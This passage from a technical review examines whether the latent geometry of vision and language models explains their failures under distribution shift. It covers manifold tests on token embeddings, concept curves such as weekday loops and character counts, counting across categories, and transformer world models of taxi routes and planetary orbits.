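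For example, if α/γ = 0.7, accuracies of 80%, 95% and 99% fall to about 72%, 87% and 95%. Every classifier loses accuracy, but their order stays the same. The argument fails if someone chooses the direction of the shift after seeing the classifier, as happens with adversarial examples.

This pattern limits what latent geometry can explain. If each network's latent space were disordered in its own way, networks with equal test accuracy should differ in accuracy after a shift, but on the new CIFAR-10 images they barely do. The loss of accuracy on these images is also unlikely to come from a defect that only deep networks share, because random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which have no learned latent space, fall on the same line.

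### Where the line breaks

Random noise is an exception. Suppose feature A has class centres at 2 and −2 with a standard deviation of 1, while feature B has centres at 0.2 and −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses either feature alone is 97.7% accurate. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features lowers accuracy to 92% with A and 58% with B. If the noise added to each feature instead matches that feature's standard deviation, accuracy falls to 92% with either one.

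Miller and colleagues found the same contrast in CIFAR-10. When they gave the noise the same variances and correlations as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. In the example, a classifier that uses B must be ten times as steep as one that uses A to produce equally large differences in score. Steepness therefore distinguishes classifiers that ordinary test accuracy cannot, but mainly for disturbances in directions where natural images vary little. This agrees with the earlier experiments, in which penalising the Jacobian protected networks against pixel noise but barely improved their accuracy on a different digit dataset.

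The linear relationship between accuracy on original and shifted data broke down more severely for tissue slides from a new hospital. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The spread remained after averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. The shift came largely from differences in staining and imaging. These slides would be a good test for geometric measures because accuracy at the original hospitals predicts so little about accuracy at the new one.

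Pretraining can also move networks to a different line. On wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch, and the strength of weight decay also affected the line. On CIFAR-10 and satellite images, however, pretrained networks stayed on the original line after training on the task. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) examines how noisy data can also disrupt the relationship.

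Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, later estimated accuracy after a shift without using labels. They measured how often pairs of networks give the same answer, and found that agreement on shifted data is also linearly related to agreement on the original data. This linear relationship seems to hold only for neural networks, unlike the one for accuracy, so it may depend on something particular to how they learn.

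*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ways of predicting accuracy after a shift. Rankings based on agreement had a correlation of 0.926 with the true rankings on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects and 0.979 on microscope images of cells. The original justification for using agreement assumed that networks' confidence matches their accuracy. That was no longer true here, but agreement still worked. These methods use only outputs, so any geometric measure meant to predict failure should have to outperform them.

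### Unfamiliar images cluster less

Latent geometry can be used to see where shifted inputs fall in the latent space, as well as to predict accuracy. In *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025) trained one ResNet-18 on MNIST digits and another on CIFAR-10. They applied persistent homology to the 512-dimensional second-to-last layer. For unfamiliar inputs, they used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with the first network and CIFAR-100 with the second.

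Each measurement took 150 latent points at random and averaged the lifetimes of their clusters. Each point starts as its own cluster. When two clusters merge, one of them ends, and its lifetime is the distance at which they merged. For points at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, the merges happen at distances of 1 and 4, so the average lifetime is 2.5. The measurement was repeated 50,000 times for each set of images.

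| Network | Training images | Test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on MNIST | 1.00–1.12 | 1.00–1.11 | 1.30–1.46 |
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | 1.45–1.59 | 1.53–1.72 | 2.27–2.46 |

The ranges are 95% intervals for the average lifetime. Test images clustered almost as tightly as training images, while unfamiliar images stayed farther apart. Datta and colleagues conclude that the networks simplify the topology of familiar data but not of unfamiliar data.

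The average lifetime of clusters measures the spacing between neighbouring points, so calling this result "topology" overstates it. Loops, which would be better evidence of a complicated shape, were short-lived for all the images and did not clearly distinguish familiar from unfamiliar ones. The number of classes may explain part of the difference in spacing. A sample of 150 images contains about 15 from each CIFAR-10 class but only one or two from each CIFAR-100 class, so even a network that arranged all 100 classes perfectly would place the points in the second sample farther apart. A fairer comparison would use ten unfamiliar classes.

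The greater spacing is compatible with the earlier finding by Kang and colleagues that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker activations, because the size of activations and the spacing between them are separate properties. For example, two familiar images of one class might lie 10 units from the origin and 1 unit apart, while two unfamiliar images lie 5 units from the origin and 3 units apart.

Datta and colleagues tested images in batches, so their measure cannot show which image in a batch is unfamiliar. They also did not test whether a network was more likely to be wrong when its latent points were farther apart.

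### Detecting unfamiliar inputs does not measure accuracy

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, using radar images of ten types of target. Real radar images are expensive to collect, so they trained networks on simulated ones with heavy random noise added. They then tested the networks on simulated images without the noise, on real images from a similar viewing angle, and on real images of two of the target types from a steeper angle.

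The test for unfamiliar inputs scaled every latent point to length 1 and measured its distance to the nearest training point. It flagged an image if this distance exceeded the 99th percentile for training images. The table shows the share of images flagged and the share classified correctly for four networks, chosen to span the range of accuracy on real images.

| Network | Simulated, no noise | Real, similar angle | Real, steeper angle |
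|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% flagged, 98% correct | 30% flagged, 69% correct | 88% flagged, 26% correct |
| B | 92% flagged, 91% correct | 30% flagged, 80% correct | 89% flagged, 68% correct |
| C | 48% flagged, 99% correct | 16% flagged, 81% correct | 82% flagged, 45% correct |
| D | 91% flagged, 93% correct | 32% flagged, 87% correct | 96% flagged, 81% correct |

Every network flagged more of the clean simulated images than of the real images from a similar angle, yet classified the simulated ones more accurately. The clean images probably lie away from the training points because they lack the noise present in every training image, while the features that identify the target remain intact. On the steeper images, network D flagged the most and was also the most accurate. A large displacement in latent space does not reduce accuracy if it lies along directions that do not affect the readout.

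Within a single dataset, distance still helps somewhat to predict whether a network is right. On the real images from a similar angle, network A was right for 76% of unflagged images and 52% of flagged ones, and the other three networks showed smaller gaps in the same direction. Across all 50 networks that Rainey and colleagues trained, the share of unflagged images in this dataset correlated with accuracy (r = 0.36). The correlations on the other datasets were not statistically significant.

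*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) finds a similarly weak relationship on ordinary photographs. Across 56 models, detection of unfamiliar images improved with ImageNet accuracy up to about 76% accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, detection worsened slightly as accuracy rose (correlation −0.08).

Radar networks trained on simulated images without the added noise scored only 11% to 26% on a set of real images, while those trained with it scored 73% to 92%. Rainey and colleagues suggest that the noise makes networks less sensitive to the background and to individual pixels. If so, this would be a case where reducing roughness greatly helps under a realistic shift. However, they did not measure sensitivity, and they used the same real images to choose the strength of the noise, so the scores with noise are somewhat inflated.

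The 50 networks also differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracy ranged from 88% to 97% on noisy simulated images held out from training, and from 11% to 96% on the steeper real images. The real-image test has only 114 images of two target types, which exaggerates the spread, but the range is still far too wide for ordinary test accuracy to be a useful guide.

### How much damage is a shared displacement?

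If the common displacement that *NEO* found in corrupted images causes most of the damage, subtracting it should restore most of the lost accuracy. The paper writes the latent point of a corrupted image as

h(x̃) = h(x) + Δ + Δ_c + δ,

where h(x) is the latent point of the clean image, Δ is the displacement common to all images, Δ_c is the extra displacement common to images of class c, and δ is specific to the image. The method estimates Δ without clean images by assuming that clean latent points average to zero, which is approximately true under neural collapse. It simply subtracts the average of the corrupted latent points seen so far.

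Removing a Δ estimated from images of a single ImageNet class raised accuracy on the other 999 classes by more than 3 points. But removing Δ recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to corruption. For a mid-sized vision transformer, average accuracy over 15 strong corruptions rose from 55.6% to 59.2%. Accuracy under a change in brightness, the mildest corruption, was 77.9%, and accuracy on clean images is probably at least that high. If so, corruption lowered accuracy by at least 22 points on average, and removing Δ recovered 3.6 of them, or about a sixth at most.

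Nearly half of the average gain came from one corruption, reduced contrast, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2%. For Gaussian noise, accuracy rose only from 57.0% to 57.7%, even though re-centring aligned the corrupted latent points much better with the clean ones. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for points in the same direction from the origin and 0 for points at right angles, rose from −0.44 to 0.49.

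Alignment can improve without affecting accuracy. Suppose the readout uses only the sign of the first of two latent coordinates, and noise moves a point from (1, 0) to (1, −5). The cosine similarity falls to about 0.2. Re-centring restores it to 1, but the prediction was already correct. Something similar probably happens with Gaussian noise, since the transformer classified 57% of the images correctly even though their latent points were, on average, more than 90 degrees from the clean ones.

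For most corruptions, the remaining damage must come from displacements that vary between classes or images, or from earlier layers. Variation between images could come from a rough encoder or from strong noise and blur, which destroy information that no encoder could recover, and re-centring cannot separate these causes.

Results from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, suggest that earlier layers matter for some corruptions. Re-centring the last layer alone raised average accuracy from 23.7% to 25.7%, and also updating the batch normalisation statistics, which resets the average and spread of activations throughout the network, raised it to 31.5%. On images with elastic distortions, accuracy was 12% without correction, 15% with re-centring alone and 41% with both. Much of this damage therefore came from a systematic change in the average and spread of activations. Under Gaussian noise,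 the combination reduced accuracy from 21% to 14%, while re-centring alone raised it to 23%.

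## Measurements of geometry inside language models

Text changes by at least one symbol at a time, so it cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts as an image can. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up each token's embedding in a table. This embedding is the token's first latent point. The table in the smallest version of GPT-2 (2019) holds 50,257 embeddings with 768 coordinates each. "Monitor" has the same embedding as a noun and as a verb, and only later layers, which combine it with the surrounding tokens, can separate the two meanings.

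### Counting neighbours in the token table

Robinson and colleagues, who found the apparent cusps and pinch points in Mistral 7B, tested whether token embeddings could be a random sample from a manifold. For each token, they counted the tokens within a radius r and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. The slope of this curve estimates the local dimension. On an evenly covered flat sheet, for example, doubling the radius quadruples the count, so the slope is 2. On a manifold, the slope should not change abruptly at small radii.

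They also tested a looser model, the fiber bundle, which allows the slope to change in one way. The long strip of paper mentioned earlier is a simple example, with a long direction (the base) and the same short cross-section (the fiber) at every point along it. The slope is 2 while a circle of radius r fits inside the strip, and it falls to 1 once the circle sticks out on both sides. Robinson and colleagues prove that on a smooth fiber bundle, the slope can only fall as r grows.

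A rise in the slope is therefore inconsistent with both models. For example, if a thin thread leads into a wide disc, the slope around a point on the thread is 1 until the growing circle around that point reaches the disc. The slope then rises because the circle includes part of a two-dimensional region.

Robinson and colleagues illustrate the test with the GPT-2 tokens for the dollar, cent and hash signs. The curves for the dollar and hash signs bend only in ways that a fiber bundle allows. The curve for the cent sign has two bends, and the slope rises at one of them. This rise does not meet their significance threshold of 0.001, so the cent sign is not among the rejections in the table.

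| Model | Tokens tested | Reject a manifold | Reject a fiber bundle | 0.1% of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 50 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 50 |

The last column gives the number of false rejections expected by chance at a threshold of 0.001, with no correction for the number of tests. Robinson and colleagues report using such a correction and found that the results barely depended on the threshold, which is evidence against chance. But the counts for the manifold test are suspiciously close to those in the last column, and the published p-values are spread fairly evenly up to 0.001, whereas strong effects would bunch them near zero. If these p-values are uncorrected, most of the listed tokens could be false rejections. Even then, the most extreme token in each model would remain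 significant after correction at the usual 5% level, so the conclusion that the whole table is not a manifold is safer than the list of irregular tokens.

The rejected tokens include "affect", "monitor" and "wins", and Robinson and colleagues suggest that words with several meanings cause irregularities. This explanation is weak, because many such words are not on the lists. Llemma and Mistral also have identical sets of tokens, but no readable token appears on both of their lists. Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* that each token's local dimension was similar across language models. The variation in dimension therefore seems to be real and shared across token tables, but the particular set of tokens that fail the manifold test may not be.

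The test also assumes that the tokens are a random sample from some continuous space. But a vocabulary is a finite list, and there need not be a meaningful point halfway between "donor" and "wins". Uneven density can also look like an irregular shape. If a token lies just outside a tight cluster on a flat sheet, the number of tokens in a circle around it jumps when the circle grows enough to reach the cluster. In an early version of the paper, the estimated short-range dimension for Llemma was over a million, although its embeddings have only 4,096 coordinates. At least some of the slopes therefore reflect the spacing of a finite set of points instead of the dimension of an underlying space.

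### From the table to the answer

An irregular token table matters for reliability only if the irregularity affects the model's output. Robinson and colleagues argue that context cannot permanently remove it. The space of prompts of a given length is a product of copies of the token space, one for each position. If the token space has a pinch point, adding copies should not smooth it away. Taking a product can smooth some other spaces. Bing's dogbone space is not a manifold, but its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. Such exceptions are much stranger than a pinch point, so the argument is still plausible for the irregularities in question.

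They also give conditions under which the irregularities reach the output. Suppose that the token space fits inside a manifold of dimension d, that each embedding has ℓ coordinates, and that someone records the model's responses over m output tokens for a context of w tokens. The conditions are that m is at most w and that

2d < (m/w) · ℓ.

The prompts then occupy at most wd dimensions, and the recorded responses provide mℓ coordinates, more than twice as many. With this many coordinates, almost every transformer produces different recorded responses for different prompts and preserves the shape of the space the prompts form, including its irregularities.

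For GPT-2, ℓ is 768. The early version of the paper estimated the dimension of GPT-2's token space as 14 over longer distances and 389 over short ones. If d is 14, recording 37 output tokens is enough for a context of 1,000 tokens, but if d is 389, no permitted number is enough, because 2d is 778, which exceeds ℓ. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends heavily on d, which is hard to estimate.

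The theorem concerns whether outputs preserve the shape of the prompt space, so even when it applies, it does not show that answers are unstable when someone rewords a prompt. Robinson and colleagues predict in their abstract that a prompt containing an irregular token will probably get a less stable response than an equivalent prompt without one. On their conference poster, they write more cautiously that irregular tokens "may result in instabilities" and suggest a link to glitch tokens, which trigger bizarre responses. They did not measure any of this. A direct test would replace ordinary words with irregular synonyms of similar frequency and compare how much the answers change.

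All four models also date from 2023 or earlier. The evidence concerns their input tables, not the layers that do most of the processing.

### Loops and curves in later layers

Studies of later layers have found more orderly geometry. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, lists loops for days and months in language models, and smooth curves for years and for positions in a line of text. Its examples of smooth colour surfaces come from image models, but Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found one in a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They filled sentence templates with different colours, recorded the activations at layer 19 and found the directions in which these varied most. The colours formed a bowl-shaped surface organised by hue and lightness. Ages and temperatures also formed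 smooth shapes.

Bhalla and colleagues then moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so the model's later layers respond to these directions. They caution that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody has shown that the activations satisfy the strict definition.

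The most detailed example is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line, although it receives tokens, not characters. The researchers averaged the activations at an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance.

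They tested whether the model uses this curve. Erasing the six dimensions greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In a prompt with 42 characters on the current line, they replaced the activations in these dimensions with the averages for other character counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. These results are good causal evidence, stronger than a picture of the curve alone.

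### Why a rippled curve can be an efficient code

The curve for character counts bends sharply and ripples, and Gurnee and colleagues explain why this shape is useful. If the counts lay along a straight line, the gaps between neighbouring counts would have to be large enough to stand out from noise, and a line of 150 counts would be very long. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations, so they cannot easily use large differences in length. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid this problem but use up 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise between the two.

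A simplified version places the 150 counts around a circle, 2.4 degrees apart. The plain code for an angle θ is (cos θ, sin θ). A rippled code adds faster waves:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ) / √3.

Every point has length 1 in both codes. Neighbouring counts are 0.042 apart in the plain code and 0.090 apart in the rippled one, so the same noise is less likely to cause one count to be mistaken for another in the rippled code. The rippled code's Lipschitz constant is also about 2.2 times as high, which makes it rougher by that measure, but the roughness improves its resolution. The earlier calculation with noisy neurons led to a similar conclusion.

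The drawback of the rippled code is that distant counts interfere with each other. The cosine similarity of two counts is −0.44 when they are 30 apart, 0 at 50 apart and −0.33 at 75 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of oscillation in Claude 3.5 Haiku and called it ringing. It does little harm there because attention gives most of its weight to the strongest match.

Extra dimensions also make it easier to compare quantities. The model represents the width of the line on a second curve. Matching points on the two curves initially have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One attention component rotates the curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, which makes the match strongest just before the line is full. With only one dimension, the component could stretch or shift the counts but not rotate them.

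A model with a useful curve can still give wrong answers on unusual text. Gurnee and colleagues found character sequences that disrupt the counting mechanism, and they compare these sequences to visual illusions.

### The gaps between weekdays

Some of the smoothness in these studies comes from the method. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations for each value of a concept at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For weekdays, the curve is a loop through seven points, and it is smooth whatever the model does between them, just as a straight line through the eleven training points of the sine example would hide the wiggles.

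Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved an activation around the weekday loop at constant speed at layer 2, where most of the network still had to process it. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. When they moved the activation at layer 28, close to the output, the output changed more smoothly, which helps explain the earlier results.

If the loop is continuous, the points between two days should correspond to something. Time of day is an obvious candidate, since late Monday is close to Tuesday. Prompts such as "It was {time} on {day}" shifted the activations in the expected direction, but by no more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted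 by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the loop changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore encodes the time of day mostly outside the loop.

Another candidate is uncertainty about the day. With prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activations moved towards the centre of the loop instead of along it. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter arose because the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days in the same way. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, seven clusters remained.

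Gupta and colleagues conclude that the loop is closer to seven separate states than to a continuous ring. The low sensitivity near each day is weaker evidence than the rest, because the weekday tokens in the model's output cause part of the pattern. Weekdays are also discrete, so continuous concepts such as colour or temperature might behave differently. A plateau around each day could improve reliability, since small disturbances would not change the day. The steep regions between plateaus would be a concern if unusual inputs landed there, but they found little sign of this in the text they tested.

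### Irregular tokens and orderly concepts

The irregular token table and the orderly concept curves are compatible. Robinson and colleagues compared each token with its neighbours in all the dimensions of the input table, whereas studies of concepts usually cover a few related values, average over many contexts and look at a handful of dimensions in a later layer. The weekday loop involves only seven words, so it is not evidence about the neighbourhood of "laughable". Fewer than 0.2% of tokens in each model failed the manifold test, but failure to reject a manifold for the remaining tokens is not evidence that they lie on one.

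Numbers and dates may show how both patterns can occur together. In GPT-2's input embedding table, numbers, months and weekdays form a separate group with unusually few local dimensions, while most single words have many more. A family of related tokens can thus be orderly even if the whole table is a patchwork with no single dimension, like the latent points that Shrivastava and colleagues found in convolutional autoencoders.

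The choice of concepts may make the later layers look tidier than they are. Researchers tend to study concepts with a known order, because they need that order to recognise a curve. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concept geometry, covers only animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years, partly because earlier work had studied them. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports curved representations of the probability distributions that a language model infers from its input. It leaves open how to extend this work to broader natural language, because continuous quantities are harder to identify there. It is therefore unclear how common smooth curves are among concepts like fairness or legal liability, which have no agreed scale.

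### Geometry and errors on unfamiliar inputs

Studies that relate geometry to performance have given mixed results. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models that varied in size, amount of data and training settings. They measured the effective rank of each model's output table, which converts the last latent point into a score for each token. Like the participation ratio, effective rank estimates how many directions are effectively in use. Four directions with strengths of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of about 2.2.

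Models with a higher effective rank usually had a lower loss on text like their training data, but there were many exceptions. Effective rank did not reliably predict performance on a separate collection of computer code, although loss on familiar text predicted it well. This shift was fairly mild, because the training data also contained code. Other geometric measures, including measures of the final layer's activations, were also unreliable predictors. Batch size and weight decay strongly affected effective rank, so it partly reflects training choices. These measures describe the spread of directions, so the results do not rule out a link between errors and roughness or fracture.

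Effective rank was more useful for predicting how models would respond to changes in their weights. When Kulkarni and colleagues rounded the weights to save memory, models with a severely reduced rank lost the most performance, even if they had done well before the rounding. As with the skull networks, good outputs did not guarantee that a network would tolerate changes to its weights.

A model's geometry may also depend on which combinations it saw in training. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) trained small models on between 4% and 64% of the examples in SCAN, a dataset of simple commands. The angles between concepts changed with both the share of examples and the size of the model. The geometry of one model's concepts may therefore be a poor predictor of where another model will fail on new combinations.

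Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) went further in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* by changing the geometry directly. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The model was always right when the month's number plus the offset was at most 12, but its accuracy over sums up to 96 was only 36.3%. The model represents these numbers on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps. On the circle for 5, for example, 3 and 8 should share a point, but the points are scattered.

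Todd and colleagues trained a small set of added weights to move the points towards their ideal positions, using only sums up to 24 and none of the correct answers. Accuracy over all sums rose to 73.3%, about the same as the 71.9% from ordinary training on the answers. This is encouraging evidence that a geometric objective can improve performance beyond the range of the training examples.

The cleaner circles explain little of the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 most-changed directions recovered most of the gain, so training on the circles must have changed something else that mattered more.

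The line-breaking task shows even more clearly that tidy geometry and good performance are different things. Llama represents character counts on a curve close to a helix. Todd and colleagues trained one version of the model on correct line breaks and another on the shape of the helix, using lines of up to 150 characters. They tested both on lines of up to 300 characters.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Fit to an ideal helix (R²) | Average error, in characters |
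|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained on correct line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

Training on the helix helped, but the version with the cleanest helix made larger errors than the version whose helix had hardly changed. Copying the improved helix from either version into the original model reduced its error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters.

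## Tests of whether a model's internal concepts hold up in new conditions

Researchers can also look for fracture by testing one concept in many contexts. If a model encodes counting once, it should count cities as well as it counts chemicals. If it has several unconnected encodings of counting, as the fractured entangled representation hypothesis predicts, it may count well in some contexts and badly in others. Researchers look for this pattern in the model's answers, or check whether a linear probe trained in one context works in another.

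Uneven results do not prove fracture, because at least three other things can cause them. The training data may have left out some contexts. The probe may have picked up a pattern, such as a common phrase, that accompanies the concept in only one context. Or the model may have a single intact encoding of the concept but not use it in every context.

More training in the weak context would probably help in all of these cases, so improvement alone does little to distinguish them. A more informative test is whether the improvement carries over to other contexts, as it should if the contexts share an encoding. If a probe is suspect, researchers can test whether a better one, perhaps at another layer, works in contexts left out of its training. An unused concept should start to work when a prompt calls for it directly or when someone strengthens it in the activations.

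### Counting different things

Kumar and colleagues cite the best-known example, in which GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, made counting errors that depended on the objects it was counting. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) ran a controlled test of this effect in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*. They asked four language models from 2024 and 2025 to count the items in lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis. The lists had clear separators and no duplicates. The gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst category was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2.

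The two smaller gaps may be noise. The published gaps are all multiples of 1/80, which suggests 80 lists per category. With 80 lists, a model whose true accuracy was 50% in all six categories would still show an average gap of about 14 points between its best and worst categories. The gap for o3 is far too large to be noise, and the gap for Claude probably is too.

Naming the separator or putting tags around each item barely changed those two gaps, so trouble finding the items' boundaries is not the main cause. In another control, every list had the same number of tokens, and all the gaps exceeded 25 points. This control is flawed because categories with short items then have more items to count.

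The pattern for o3 looks like fracture, but the study measured only the model's answers. A single counting mechanism would also give uneven results if earlier layers marked cities more clearly than chemicals. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by finding the activations that hold the running count for a list of cities and copying them into a list of chemicals, much as Gurnee and colleagues did with character counts. If the answer changes to match the copied count, the two categories share an encoding. If it doesn't, but the same procedure works between two lists of cities, separate encodings become more likely.

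Comparable tests on models from 2026 use images and video. *CountVideoBench* (2026) tested sixteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,600 videos that each showed one kind of object. For twelve of the models, accuracy varied by less than five points between colours. As the number of objects grew, each model's accuracy fell in a similar way for every shape and colour. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, counted fewer than 10 objects very accurately and more than 28 poorly. A single counting mechanism would produce this pattern, although red and blue shapes differ much less than cities and chemicals do.

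In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), every model could count fewer objects in photographs than in pictures of dots. The best model on photographs of 8 to 80 objects, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gave the exact number for only 52% of them. Objects in photographs overlap and vary in size, so the drop may come from vision rather than from separate concepts of number.

### A street map recovered from taxi routes

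In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each example listed a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "south-west". The models never received the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes under varied traffic, and one from random walks.

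Nearly all the next turns the models predicted were legal, and 97% of the shortest-route model's routes were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed a map from routes that the random-walk model generated. This map contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass above others. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors do not explain the flaws in the first map.

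They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, varied traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

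A single detour was usually enough to make the shortest-route model fail. Its training routes averaged just under 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of similar routes would include one, and about a third failed. Missing training data is a plausible explanation, because shortest routes contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. The random-walk model was trained on many wandering routes and handled most detours. But when each detour forced the turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, its share of valid routes fell to 51% at a detour rate of 75%.

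Another test seemed to give more direct evidence of fracture. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, a model should treat the same continuations as legal for both. The random-walk model scored 0.50 out of 1, and the others scored 0.10 or less. The models behaved as if they encoded one place differently depending on how the taxi got there.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. Editing the activations to encode a different intersection usually changed the next turn to match, so the model also uses this map. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected from the continuation test, including 94 pairs that had failed it, the activations for both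 routes encoded the same, correct intersection.

They trace the failures to superposition. The model represents intersections in relatively few dimensions (244 hold 90% of the variance), so the directions for different intersections overlap. When the signal for the current position weakens, interference from other intersections can make an illegal turn more likely. The signal was especially weak after at least 60 turns with at least 20 remaining. Such states made up 0.1% of ordinary routes and 5.4% of routes in a test with distant destinations. The failure is therefore closer to entanglement than to fracture, and missing training data contributes to it.

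Strengthening the correct position signal after every turn raised the share of fully legal routes in that test from 91.5% to 97.3%. Under forced detours, it raised the success rate from 63.1% to 71.9%. These gains prove that weak position signals cause some of the failures, but about three quarters of the detour failures remained.

The models trained on shortest routes and on varied traffic are better candidates for fracture. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify position for only 13% and 17% of intersections in these models, respectively. Their method averages the activations for each intersection over many routes, so it would work badly either if the model barely encoded most intersections or if it encoded each one differently for different routes. Training separate probes on routes arriving from the north and from the south could help distinguish these explanations. If the representation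 were fractured, each probe would work on its own routes and fail on the others.

### Planets without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits can apply the law behind them to a new task. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

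The predicted forces were poor. To find the rule behind them, the researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

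Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. However, all five formulas describe predictions from one fine-tuned model. If no simple formula fits a function well, a search can return a different bad fit for each sample, just as fitting straight lines to different stretches of a curve gives different lines. The experiment therefore shows that the model did not apply Newton's law, but not that it was fractured into five other laws.

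The model may never have needed the concept of force. Johannes Kepler predicted planetary positions by treating orbits as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on simplified orbits and found that what a model encoded depended on how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probe read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The model with 100 positions predicted more accurately, so lacking a precise force concept did not hurt its performance on the original task.

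Liu and colleagues also found a fault in the original model's input format, which represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens without indicating which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. After training, the embeddings still mapped space only roughly (R² of 0.86), and a circular orbit appeared on that map as a fuzzy cloud. This irregular geometry plausibly makes it harder for the model to compute gravity, which requires accurate distances.

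In another of the 2025 tests, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of 450 positions from an orbit, with the force at 10 of them, and asked for the missing values. Most of the predictions were poor. The most likely explanation is that the models had the relevant concept but did not use it, since they can state Newton's law but the prompt did not say that the values were forces. Repeating the test with the quantity named would show how much of the failure came from not recognising the problem.

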